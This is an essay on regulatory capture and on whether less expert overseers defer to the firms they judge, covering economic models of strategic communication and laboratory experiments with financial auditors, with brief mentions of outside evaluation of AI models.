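# Do less expert overseers defer to the parties they oversee? Regulatory capture and expertise gaps in auditing

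## What counts as deference, and how it differs from reasonable trust

Regulators, inspectors and auditors judge products that the makers usually understand better than they do. For example, a manufacturer might send an inspector at a safety agency a calculation indicating that a pressure vessel will hold under the heaviest load the plant can put on it. The calculation uses the firm's own software and test data. The inspector has neither, and she could not rerun the calculation in the few weeks she has. She can read the summary, ask questions and compare the result with vessels she has seen before, but she must then accept or reject the calculation.

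If she accepts, an outsider could say that she gave way to the firm, or that she sensibly trusted engineers who know the vessel better than she does. Economists and political scientists have argued over cases like this for more than half a century, mostly under the name of regulatory capture. The same problem now arises when outsiders test AI models that only the companies building them know well.

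An overseer is a regulator, inspector, auditor or evaluator who must judge a firm or its product. The expertise gap is the difference between what the firm knows about its product and what the overseer can find out or understand without help. Deference means siding with the firm's view or interest further than the overseer's information justifies. Warranted reliance means accepting the firm's account because, on the evidence, it is more likely to be right than the overseer's own estimate. Deference and warranted reliance are both defined by what the overseer could know at the time, so whether a pressure vessel later bursts does not prove whether its inspector deferred.

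Some invented numbers make the difference plainer. Suppose the firm's calculations give the wrong answer in 5 cases out of 100 and the inspector's rough check in 20, and suppose the two err independently. Over 100 cases they will disagree about 23 times, and the firm will be right in 19 of those. An inspector who sides with the firm is relying on it with good reason. Now let the firm's engineers, under pressure to ship, get 30 out of 100 wrong. The two sides disagree in 38 cases and the firm is right in only 14. If the inspector had grounds to suspect the pressure and still sides with the firm, she is deferring, although her behaviour has not changed at all. (Even in the happier case, a 4-in-23 chance that the firm is wrong may be too much where a mistake kills people. She can believe the firm and still ask for another test.)

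A high approval rate does not by itself show that an overseer is deferring. If 97 of every 100 designs submitted to an agency are sound, an inspector who never errs approves 97, and one who never rejects a design approves all 100. Strict inspection can even raise the approval rate, because firms hold back designs they expect to fail. An agency that approves 60 percent of designs may still be deferring too much if only half are sound. The relevant measure is how often the overseer approves unsound designs, and calculating it requires some way to identify those designs other than the overseer's own decisions.

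### Regulatory capture

Early work on capture looked at whole industries rather than single decisions. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He wrote that industries want the state to subsidize them, control the entry of rivals, hamper substitute products, and fix prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but later writers have attached it to him. In his theory, officials serve industry because they are politically rewarded for it, not because they are ignorant or fooled, so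 the theory doesn't require an expertise gap.

Stigler's evidence shows how hard it is to infer an industry's influence from the rules a state adopts. He compared the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances (and so competed less with trucks), and where more of the highways had good surfaces. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler read the railroad result as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on Carpenter, argue that thinly populated states have long freight hauls and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature with only the public in mind might have set the same limits. Stigler also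 mentions, in passing, a rule that road safety can hardly explain. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's payload at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and at 14,000 if it served only one and so did not compete with the railroad.

In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Daniel Carpenter (2013) argues that generations of researchers have found that agency decisions correlate with what industry wants, but few have ruled out other explanations. These include ordinary political representation, a rational weighing of differences between firms, and an overlap between the industry's interest and the public's.

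By the time Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the field in *Regulatory Capture*, the concept of capture had widened from the purchase of regulation to the several ways of influencing a regulator who has discretion and private information. His review covers revolving doors, lobbying through information, coercive pressure and influence over committees, so it includes regulators whom the industry persuades or frightens as well as those it rewards. Dal Bó also called empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce", and Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, still thought this broadly correct some years later.

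The most demanding definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. On their account, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

- an account of the public interest specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong;
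- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Evidence that an industry benefited from regulation is not enough to show capture, since the benefit can come from drift, coincidence, mistakes or a rule that also serves the public. Evidence of motive is not enough either, because every regulated firm has one. Carpenter and Moss criticise the use of a letter often cited as evidence of capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the new commission would in time come round to the railroads' view. The letter shows that one interested observer predicted capture, but it contains no evidence of what the commission then did.

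In another supposed classic case of capture, the Federal Radio Commission declined in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep rivals out. Moss and Carpenter report research by Moss and Decker that found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

Carpenter and Moss concede that this high bar may lead people to miss real cases, but they think over-diagnosis is more common. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest thing to a full demonstration of capture, they find the industry's causal role hard to prove. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture’s third face of power*, likewise writes that social scientists have struggled to identify and define the process empirically. Dickinson (2026), writing on AI law in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on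 Stigler and on the concentrated benefits and scattered costs of badly designed rules to argue that the large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. That prediction may well prove right, but a finding of capture would require tracing a company's part in bending a particular rule.

Carpenter and Moss also insist that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the value of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the lowest net benefit at which the regulation is worth having. Capture is strong when B − K − C < η. If a rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and η is zero, capture that wastes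 15 is weak and capture that wastes 50 is strong. The test depends on results, not motives, so, oddly, an agency that serves only the industry counts as weakly captured as long as the public still comes out ahead.

Capture and deference overlap, but either can occur without the other. An inspector who is intimidated by a firm's engineers may defer to them even if the firm never tried to influence her. If an industry gets the laws it wants, it has captured regulation, however faithfully inspectors then apply those laws. Some of what looks like capture is also warranted reliance. Moss and Carpenter cite work by McCarty on complex industries, where regulators who pursue the public interest may seem to favor firms simply because they need the firms' information. On this account, the result can still be better than either a ban or no regulation.

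### Three possible causes

An overseer might side with a firm too readily because she lacks knowledge, has career ties to the industry, or depends on the firm for money or access. Each of these causes would have different effects on its own, but they tend to occur together, which makes much of the evidence hard to interpret.

Suppose the inspector has a secure public salary, a legal right to see everything, and no past or future in the industry, so that ignorance is the only remaining explanation for her mistakes. Those mistakes should then decrease as she gets training, data or time, and she should treat a firm that hires former inspectors the same as one that never does. But ignorance alone can cause errors in either direction. An inspector who cannot follow a calculation may reject sound vessels out of caution. Ignorance leads to leniency only if something else biases her errors toward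 approval. For example, she may fail to allow for the firm's stake in the answer, or her agency may require her to justify every refusal but no approvals.

Deference caused by career ties should follow a different pattern. An inspector who has the software, data and salary she needs may still pass a vessel she knows is flawed, because the firm may offer her a job later or because she used to work there. More training would not help. We would expect her to be lenient toward likely employers or former colleagues and, if a future job is the motive, to become less lenient if the law bars her from taking it. De Chiara and Schwarz argue in a formal model that the revolving door, the movement of staff between an oversight body and the firms it oversees, publicly signals a firm's commitment to reward lenient regulators. The prospect of a job could also make regulators stricter, since a firm may prefer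 to hire the official who has proved most competent, and being strict can build a reputation for competence.

An expert with no wish to work in the industry can still depend on the firm they oversee. An auditor whom the firm chooses and pays risks losing the client by reporting bad news, and an evaluator whom the firm admits voluntarily may not be let back in. If this dependence causes leniency, the leniency should vary with who pays or controls access, and it should disappear once a third party picks and pays the auditor or the law guarantees the evaluator access.

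The causes also affect one another. When an overseer depends on a firm for access, the firm controls how much the overseer can learn, so dependence widens the expertise gap. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, treats control over information as a route of influence separate from money. Hiring from the industry narrows the expertise gap but adds a tie between the overseer and the industry. A ban on such hiring could therefore remove that tie as a cause of deference but widen the expertise gap.

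Some deference may remain even when all three are absent. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* draws on accounts in which industry shifts a regulator's mindset independently of any change in incentives or information. This is close to what other writers call cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the industry's outlook through shared identity, status and relationships.

American bank regulators have drawn up a similar list for the narrower purpose of reviewing a bank's financial models by the bank's own staff. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance made "effective challenge" of a model depend on "incentives, competence, and influence". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it that April, and under the current text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, reviewers should have expertise, independence, and organizational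 standing. Standing is the useful addition, because an expert, independent reviewer may still change nothing if no one has to listen to her.

### Four ways to detect deference

The most direct way to check an overseer's report is to repeat the measurement. A second team with no stake in the result tests the same vessel or chimney, and researchers compare its reading with the first overseer's. A consistent gap in the firm's favour is strong evidence that the first report was too lenient, but it does not show why unless the researchers also varied something, such as who pays the overseer. The field experiments on auditors' pay did both, which gives their results unusual weight. Official accident inquiries use a rougher version of this check when engineers redo the firm's analysis, but inquiries follow failures, so they provide little evidence about the many times when trusting the firm turned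 out well.

Firms that can choose their auditor may choose a lenient one, and agencies may send their best inspectors to the worst plants, which makes good inspectors look less effective. Random assignment avoids both problems because, on average, any later difference between firms comes from the overseer or payment rule they were assigned. Laboratory experiments can easily assign people different incentives or amounts of knowledge at random, but field experiments need a regulator's cooperation.

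When researchers can't assign overseers at random, they compare different overseers of the same firm. For example, two inspectors might visit one plant in successive years, or two agencies might take turns examining one bank. Because the firm stays roughly the same, a difference in findings reflects the overseers more than the firm. Comparisons of more and less expert inspectors rely on this method. Researchers can also apply it to career records when a departing official and a colleague who stays have judged the same company, and could apply it to AI when two outside evaluators test the same model. The method shows which overseer is more lenient but not which is right, since the stricter one may be wrong more often.

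Experiments can remove that doubt by using questions with a known answer. An experimenter plants an error in a set of accounts, or gives a judge and a better-informed adviser a problem that the experimenter has already solved, and counts how often the judge makes a mistake by following the adviser. The experimenter also controls what the judge is told, and so can calculate how much trust that information justified and compare it with how much she gave. This method can therefore separate deference from warranted reliance more cleanly than the others. The experiments with auditors and with advised judges use it. They are less realistic, however, because a participant who spends an hour on a planted error has no client to lose and no colleagues she will have to face again next year.

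## Models of an overseer who knows less than the firm

An inspector who cannot rerun a firm's calculation still knows that the firm wants a good result. Economists have modelled how much she can learn from the firm anyway, and when she would do better to let the firm decide. In most of these models the overseer makes the best possible use of what she knows, so her behaviour is a baseline for judging real overseers.

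### Advice that no one can check

In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender (here, the firm) sends a message to a receiver (the overseer), who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because sending a message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and the receiver can't check whether it is true.

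Let the true safety of a product be a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The firm knows θ and the overseer does not. The overseer gives the product a rating a, and her loss is the squared error, (a − θ)². The firm wants the rating to exceed θ by a fixed amount b, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². Both sides know b. A firm with a poor product therefore wants a rating slightly above the truth rather than the highest possible rating, and this partial agreement with the overseer makes useful advice possible.

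If the overseer believes whatever exact number the firm reports, the firm will add b to the truth. If she expects that and subtracts b, the firm will add 2b, and if she subtracts 2b, it will add 3b. The overseer therefore cannot trust an exact report in a single exchange unless b is zero.

Vaguer reports can be. Let the firm say only which of several ranges θ falls in. The overseer's best response is to rate the product at the midpoint of that range. At the cut-off between two neighbouring ranges, the firm must be indifferent between the two messages, or else firms near the cut-off would switch. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, works through this case. Call the cut-offs x₀ = 0, x₁, and so on up to x_N = 1. A firm whose true safety is exactly xᵢ wants a rating of xᵢ + b, and it is indifferent when that number lies halfway between the two midpoints:

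xᵢ + b = ½ [ (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ)/2 + (xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Rearranging gives

xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) + 4b

so each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has width w, the N ranges fill the scale when Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since w must be positive, N distinguishable messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Another set of lecture notes, Dean's *Cheap Talk* (2017), reaches an equivalent condition. The firm can send two distinguishable messages if b is below 1/4, three if it is below 1/12, and four if it is below 1/24. *Who Says What* (2026) gives the maximum number of messages as the whole-number part of ½ + ½√(1 + 2/b).

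If b = 0.05, three messages are possible, since 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1, but four are not, since 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is above 1. The lowest range is 0.133 wide, the next 0.333 and the highest 0.533, which puts the cut-offs at 0.133 and 0.467. The overseer gives a rating of 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. The first cut-off is correct because a firm with true safety 0.133 wants a rating of 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.3.

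*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, gives the expected losses. The overseer's expected loss is the sum of the cubed widths divided by 12, or about 0.016 in this example. With no information, she would rate everything 0.5 and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The firm's advice therefore removes about four-fifths of her expected loss, even though it is vague and self-interested.

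The firm's loss always exceeds the overseer's by b², so here it is about 0.018. If the overseer could learn the exact truth, the firm would lose only 0.0025. The firm is therefore hurt by its own lack of credibility and would gain from a test that outsiders could trust.

These figures assume that the two sides use all three messages. They might not, because there is always another equilibrium in which the firm's message is uninformative and the overseer ignores it. Crawford and Sobel argue for the most informative equilibrium on the grounds that both sides prefer it before the firm learns θ. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that equilibria of this form exist and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.

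### When to let the firm decide

The overseer could also let the firm set the rating. The firm would choose θ + b, and she would lose exactly b² (assuming the rating scale runs a little past 1). With b = 0.05 her loss is 0.0025, less than a sixth of what it is when she decides for herself on the firm's advice. Her loss is smaller because the advice gives her only a rough idea of θ, while the ratings the firm sets are always too high by just b.

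With b = 0.3, even two messages are impossible, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is more than 1. Nothing the firm tells the overseer is informative. She loses 0.09 if she lets the firm decide, slightly more than the 0.083 she loses if she ignores it.

| Firm's bias b | Distinguishable messages | Overseer's loss with advice | Overseer's loss if the firm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
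| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this version of the model, the overseer does better by letting the firm decide whenever its advice is informative. With N messages, the loss from relying on advice is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Once N reaches 2, the second term alone is at least b², which is the loss from letting the firm decide. For b between 0.25 and about 0.289, the overseer should ignore the firm's advice but still let it decide.

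Real overseers usually have some estimate of their own. Suppose an overseer must choose between her estimate, with an expected squared error of s², and the firm's decision, with a squared error of b², where b is the amount by which the firm exaggerates. If her loss is the squared error, she should let the firm decide when s² is greater than b². For example, she should let the firm decide if her estimate is typically off by 0.1 and the firm exaggerates by 0.05. If training then cuts her typical error to 0.04, she should decide herself. If the firm's engineers also make honest mistakes, with an average squared error of e² and no bias in either direction, the firm should decide only when s² exceeds b² + e².

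Under this rule, handing the decision to the firm is deference when s² is below the threshold and warranted reliance when it is above. The rule also implies that less expert overseers ought to side with the firm more often. If novices approve more than veterans do, the reason may be that their s is larger, so a researcher who wants to show deference needs some measure of s and b.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegation with advice more generally. He found that the person in charge does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed agent than to make it herself on the agent's advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In some cases, delegating to an intermediary is best.

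He also finds that keeping a right of veto typically makes the person in charge worse off unless the conflict is extreme, yet most safety regulators have that right. An overseer with a veto has trouble committing to accept the firm's choice. If she sees the firm choose 0.65 and knows that b is 0.05, she can work out that the truth is 0.60 and will want to correct the rating. A firm that expects her to interfere will choose with her reaction in mind, and its choice will no longer reveal the truth.

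The overseer also has a reason to keep the decision rather than delegate it. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision, he finds out which action suits him best. If he has to persuade the overseer, she will discount advice based on that kind of research, so he may instead gather information that is equally useful to both of them. Advice then works better than delegation. In the pressure-vessel case, the inspector's power to refuse might lead the firm to run a test that she cares about.

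### Evidence, rivals and repeated dealings

The results change a great deal if the firm can withhold information but can't lie. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik traces this approach to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose every firm has a test certificate showing its θ and can hide the certificate but not forge it. If the overseer rates silent firms at the average, 0.5, every firm above 0.5 will show its certificate. The silent firms then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 will show theirs, and so on until only the worst firm has any reason to stay silent. The overseer learns every firm's θ, even though she started with no information about any product.

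Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked how sophisticated an overseer has to be. A single interested firm will reveal everything to an overseer who assumes the worst about whatever it leaves out. But she must know what evidence the firm could have produced and which decisions it prefers. An inspector who has never heard of fatigue testing can't hold a missing fatigue test against the firm. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can make up for an overseer's lack of knowledge. If parties with sufficiently opposed interests hold the evidence, even an overseer who takes what she sees at face value can reach the right decision, because whoever would lose from a mistake has a reason to produce the missing facts.

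Someone also has to gather the evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole consider an investigator whose reward depends on the final decision. If he finds evidence both for and against a change, the two cancel out and the decision is the same as if he had found nothing. So once he has one kind, he has little reason to look for the other. Two advocates, each with a single cause, don't have this problem, but an advocate may hide evidence that hurts his side. A later section covers experiments that test whether real judges benefit from hearing opposed advisers. In product safety, there is often a more basic difficulty, which is that no rival has access to the firm's data.

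If rival advisers know θ, they can be useful even when neither can prove it. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which two advisers report θ and the overseer follows them if they agree. If they disagree, she picks an action that both dislike, so neither gains by lying alone. This works only if such an action is available and the overseer's beliefs would justify taking it.

A firm that wants approval regardless of quality cannot credibly tell the overseer that its only product is good. If it has two products, it may still be able to say credibly which is better. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods whose quality the buyer does not know, and the buyer will take at most one. By naming the better good, the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An overseer might likewise learn more by asking a firm to rank its design's weak points than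 by asking whether the design is safe. Wolitzky cautions that these equilibria may be fragile, because they require a seller who is exactly indifferent between messages to choose the truthful one.

Regulators and firms also tend to deal with each other repeatedly. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines patient parties who can renegotiate their arrangement. With squared-error losses, any outcome that survives renegotiation gives the receiver more of the gain from truth-telling than it gives the sender. In one such arrangement, the sender reports honestly and the receiver takes a compromise action, which in the example above would be a rating closer to θ than to θ + b. An outsider who measured only the product would see this rating as lenient, but the overseer would be accepting a small exaggeration in return for honest reports.

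### Bribery, complexity and future jobs

The overseer in all of these models wants the right answer, but the agency in Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) may not. Congress sets the terms for a regulated firm but can't see whether the firm's costs are low or high. The agency sometimes obtains proof that costs are low, and it can hide this proof but not invent it. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one keeps the difference as profit, so it will pay the agency to stay quiet.

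Congress can counter this in two ways. Suppose the hidden profit is $1 million, and each dollar the firm spends on favours or future jobs is worth only 50 cents to the officials. The firm can then offer them at most $500,000 in value, so Congress can reward the agency by at least that much for producing the proof. Or Congress can give the firm less to hide, by reimbursing more of its actual costs and letting it keep less of any saving. This second approach weakens the firm's incentive to be efficient, and Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of capture pushes regulation towards it. They also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress uninformed.

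In this model, the agency sides with the firm only when it has found proof that it can hide, so its failures don't come from ignorance. Giving it more expertise without changing its rewards would help it find proof more often, which would also give it more chances to keep quiet in exchange for payment from the firm. Carpenter and Moss regard Laffont and Tirole's later book on regulation as one of the closest mathematical accounts of capture, but they criticize it for offering no empirical tests and for applying only partly to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy.

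Nolan McCarty's *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014) models an agency that takes no bribes but knows less than the firms it regulates. In a complex field, an agency finds it hard to predict what a rule will do, and an agency with little capacity can't learn much without the firms' help. Public-spirited officials who rely on that help can look captured. In the simple rule, complexity raises s² and capacity lowers it. An agency may therefore go from deciding for itself to relying on the firm because the technology has become more complex, even though its officials and the firm's motives haven't changed.

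The prospect of an industry job can strengthen or weaken oversight. In *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995), Yeon-Koo Che shows that it can lead officials to learn more about the industry, because firms pay for that knowledge. Some collusion may also be worth tolerating, because the chance of a deal can lead officials to investigate more. As an invented example, suppose officials with no outside prospects investigate 20 cases in 100 properly and report everything they find. If the chance of a deal leads them to investigate 50 and bury the results of 10, the public learns the truth about 40 cases instead of 20. If they buried 35, the public would learn the truth about only 15 and be worse off.

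David Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, considers public utilities that can't easily recover the money they spend on a power station. A utility may fear that once it has built the station, the regulator will hold prices too low to repay the investment. A regulator who hopes to work for the utility has a reason to treat past investments fairly, so the utility is more willing to build. Customers may then gain from a regulator who is friendly to the firm.

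The regulatory schooling hypothesis also assumes that industry will pay for what officials know. In its benign form, officials study hard and become better overseers, while in its harmful form, they write more complicated rules than the public needs to make their own understanding of the rules scarce and valuable. Neither form requires an official to go easy on any firm, but complicated rules would widen the knowledge gap between insiders and everyone else, including the agency's next recruits.

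### Predictions that data could refute

In the example with b = 0.05, the overseer's ratings average 0.5, the same as the products' average safety, because she allows for the firm's exaggeration. If independent measurements show that ratings are too high on average, she isn't simply interpreting unverifiable advice as the model assumes. She might have good reason to rely on the firm's decision, but not if the gap is too large. If ratings are 0.2 too high and her own check would typically have been off by only 0.1, she should have used the check.

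The model also predicts that bad news from a firm will be more precise than good news. In the example, the message for the worst products covers 13 percent of the scale and the message for the best covers 53 percent. Researchers could look for this pattern in firms' submissions to their overseers. *Truthful AI Advisors* uses a related test. If an adviser sends more distinguishable messages than the theory allows, it is revealing more than a purely self-interested adviser would.

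Laffont and Tirole's theory would be hard to defend if better training made overseers less lenient but the money at stake and rewards for evidence had no effect. The regulatory schooling theory predicts that the best industry jobs go to the officials who know the most or who worked on the most complicated rules, not to the most lenient. A later section covers career records, which bear on this prediction. The verifiable-evidence models require overseers to treat a missing test as a bad sign. If overseers treat it as neutral, the argument that firms will reveal everything fails, unless a rival supplies the information.

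All the calculations with b assume the overseer knows the size of the firm's bias. Often she does not, and an overseer who lacks technical knowledge may also be a poor judge of how much the firm is exaggerating. If she believes b is 0.05 when it is really 0.3, she lets the firm decide expecting to lose 0.0025 and actually loses 0.09. If she had instead relied on a rough check that was typically off by 0.1, she would have lost only 0.01.

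Even an overseer who knows she is unsure about b can make the wrong choice by relying on her best guess of it. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3. The average is 0.15, whose square is 0.0225, so an overseer with a squared error of 0.03 might conclude that the firm should decide. But her expected loss from letting the firm decide is the average of 0 and 0.09, or 0.045, so she should make the decision herself.

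## Laboratory experiments with auditors

The models assume that an overseer asks the firm for whatever it can tell her and then discounts the answer for the firm's bias. Experiments with financial auditors have tested both assumptions. Financial auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors but get much of their evidence from the company's managers. In a laboratory, researchers can change who those managers are, or whom the auditor works for, while keeping the accounts the same.

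### Asking an older and more knowledgeable manager

Bradley Bennett and Richard Hatfield (2013) ran the experiment that bears most directly on the expertise gap. *Research Insights*, a series from the International Federation of Accountants, describes it. Bennett and Hatfield first surveyed junior auditors, who reported spending much of their time at clients' offices and often dealing with senior managers there. Every auditor had been in a meeting where the manager seemed to be getting annoyed at the interruption.

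Bennett and Hatfield recruited graduate students who had worked full time in public accounting for at least one busy season. Each played a junior auditor doing a routine task. The client's customers had sent letters confirming their accounts, and the participant had to resolve the differences where some letters did not match the client's records. The client's controller, who managed its accounts, had information that could help, and participants decided whether to ask him for it.

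The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three controllers, played by accounting professionals. One was close to the participant in age, experience and knowledge. The other two were older and more experienced, and one of them also tried to shake the participant's confidence, for example by saying that the matter was simple and he wasn't sure why she would ask. Half the participants could question the controller only in person, and the other half could email him instead.

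When the controller was their equal, 83 percent of participants chose to meet him and ask for more evidence, but only 35 percent did when he was older and more experienced. To the researchers' surprise, it made no difference whether the older controller was intimidating or polite. Participants who held back collected less evidence and reached poorer conclusions. Giving participants the option to email the older controller raised the share who asked to 69 percent, closing about 70 percent of the gap between the two groups.

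The junior auditors seem to have been avoiding an awkward conversation, and the client benefited because its records went unquestioned. The reluctant participants may have thought that an experienced controller keeps better books, so the customers had probably made the mistakes. But participants with email had the same reason to trust the books, and about twice as many of them asked. An email also takes less effort than a meeting, but effort can't be the main obstacle if 83 percent were willing to meet the younger controller. If anything, a knowledgeable controller's answers should be more useful.

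The older controller was also more experienced and knowledgeable than the younger one, so the 48-point drop could come entirely from age or rank rather than expertise. To separate these effects, an experiment would need an older controller who knew little and a younger one who knew a lot.

Parten, in *Overreliance on electronic communication leads to inaccurate financial statements, research shows*, quotes Hatfield as saying that auditors who communicate electronically request more documents but ask fewer critical questions. They also miss signs that make auditors more sceptical in a meeting, such as delayed answers and poor eye contact. Parten adds that about half of the participants who failed to collect all the evidence they needed wrote up their work vaguely or inappropriately, so a senior auditor reading the file would be less likely to notice the gap.

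Two Indonesian studies followed up the result. Annisya and Kiswara (2014), in *Efek Ketidak Cocokan Sosial Antara Staf Audit dan Manajemen Klien*, repeated the research with 90 junior auditors from accounting firms and a government audit agency, most of whom preferred email to a meeting when they needed evidence. Cahyonowati, in *Pengaruh Auditor-Client Social Mismatch dan Tipe Supervisor terhadap Kualitas Audit*, ran an experiment with accounting students, who were less likely to collect evidence when the client outranked them socially. The type of supervisor made no significant difference.

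In real audits, this kind of reluctance can be hard to distinguish from dependence on the client for access. Most of the junior auditors interviewed in Insight Magazine, published by the Illinois CPA Society, felt inexperienced and unprepared next to their clients. They also described clients who ignored requests or kept moving the audit team from room to room. One said that a single controller might answer 80 percent of an auditor's questions, so an auditor who gets on badly with him has nobody else to ask.

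In two experiments, Rimkus (2024) found that a social bond with an auditor of equal status made client managers more cooperative when the auditor was collecting evidence, but that higher-status managers were more resistant to this effect. Friendliness would therefore be least effective for junior auditors, who most need the cooperation.

### Taking the client's side

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) varied whom people worked for, but not their expertise. Their first experiment used 139 professional auditors, with an average of five years' experience, from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which accounting standards gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's proposed treatment was acceptable. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor,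 and half that they were working for an outside party who might invest in the company.

Auditors working for the company approved 29 percent of the proposals, while those working for the investor approved 21 percent (p = 0.037). Since both groups read the same facts, the difference must come from the role. The difference doesn't show which group was more accurate, because the researchers had picked cases without a clear right answer. Approval rates did not vary with the auditors' age or years of experience.

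The company's auditors also tended to value items more favourably, though the evidence is unclear. The article reports an F statistic of 4.07, which would correspond to a p-value of about 0.046, but it gives the p-value as 0.081 and treats the result as not significant.

Auditors who knew the rules leaned towards a client even in a questionnaire, where they had nothing to gain. An earlier article by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2002), offers an explanation. They argued that most bad audits come from unconscious bias, and fewer from corruption. Accounting standards often leave room for judgement, and an auditor knows her client's managers personally but not the investors. She therefore gives too much weight to facts that support the conclusion she would like to reach, while believing that her opinion is honest.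 Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call a version of this process "moral seduction".

If they are right, a different remedy is needed. The heavier criminal penalties that the United States introduced in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, deter auditors who knowingly bend the rules much more than those who believe their own reports.

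Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested the idea in two further experiments, with 112 members of the public in each. Groups of four read the same information about a company that was for sale. One person was the buyer, one was the seller, and each had an agent. The buyer and seller published valuations, and their agents endorsed these or suggested changes. Each agent, instructed to be impartial, then gave the experimenter a private valuation. Agents earned an extra $3 if their figure was within $3 million of a panel of experts' valuation of $14 million.

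The private valuations still favored each agent's own side. In the second experiment, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When the researchers asked how much the role had shifted each valuation, sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. These estimates account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two groups.

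These results support part of the claim about unconscious bias. The agents had a reason to correct their figures but did not correct them nearly enough. However, they knew they were biased, even though they badly underestimated by how much. When asked to rate how much their role had biased them on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave an average answer of 4.6. An extra $3 is also a small reward for the effort of rethinking a position they had just taken in public.

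The second experiment also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in their principal's gains, and some depended on the principal to award them future business. Pay had no significant effect on the agents' private valuations. The third experiment fixed the fee and varied the relationship, so that some agents never met their principals while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The bias appeared again (averages of $16.5 million and $11.3 million), and closeness had no significant effect on it. Each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six conditions, or about nine per condition, so the researchers could have missed a sizeable effect of pay or friendship. The result is therefore weak evidence against money as a cause. The field experiments in a later section, which changed who pays real auditors, are a much better test.

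### Identifying with the client

Auditors might also side with a client because they identify with it. Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, studied auditors who had no history with the client. Those who shared the client's values, and so identified with it more strongly, agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment. The effect disappeared when their professional identity was prominent in their minds. Making this identity more prominent also increased professional scepticism, and Bauer proposes it as a cheaper way to protect independence than forcing companies to change auditors.

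His 2011 doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, adds two qualifications. Auditors with a stronger professional identity did not agree with the client any less, even when that identity was prominent. In an experiment where the correct accounting was unambiguous, the results were inconclusive, so identification with the client may matter mainly where the rules are ambiguous.

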